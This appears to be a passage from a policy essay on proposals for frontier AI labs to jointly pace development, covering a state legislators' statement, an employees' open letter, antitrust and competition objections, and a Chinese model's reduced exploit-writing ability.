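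On 3 September, five state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The labs would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify it. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they did not see the framework as a substitute for government action.

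Some critics thought the employees had asked for too little. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the statement progress but said it was "softpedaling" the danger. Soares wanted it to mention an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Thezvi agreed with that wording but thought far fewer people would have signed the letter with it. The softer text was probably the better choice, since the immediate aim was to show agreement across rival companies.

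Tim Fist objected that the letter did not specify what any intervention would involve. The legislators were clearer about who should act and how soon, but they did not define what the labs would limit, how much evidence would prove a breach or what would happen next. Without those details, nobody can estimate q. A lab might also accept the framework in public while expecting its rivals never to agree on the terms.

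Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking it, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised the problem even as he signed the employees' statement. The problem is worse for the proposal by five state legislators, because they asked the companies to make the agreement among themselves, and their joint statement does not exempt the companies from federal law. The employees' approach, in which the US government takes part, could avoid this problem but would take longer.

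Other opponents fear that international control of AI would lead to tyranny. Thezvi dismisses this as a reaction to any form of co-operation, but the concern is reasonable if a pacing body with unlimited powers could decide who may build AI. The concern is a better argument for limiting that body's powers than for having no plan.

The hardest objection concerns companies outside the agreement, especially in China. If American labs hold back and Chinese developers do not, how soon a substitute appears depends on how far open-weight models trail the most advanced ones, a gap that recent estimates put at months. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing their lead this way. Investors also have a great deal at stake, because roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

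Chinese developers do sometimes hold back capabilities. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The model still performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier tests had used (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). An agreement that let each developer decide how much capability to remove could therefore allow more capable models than its other members expected.
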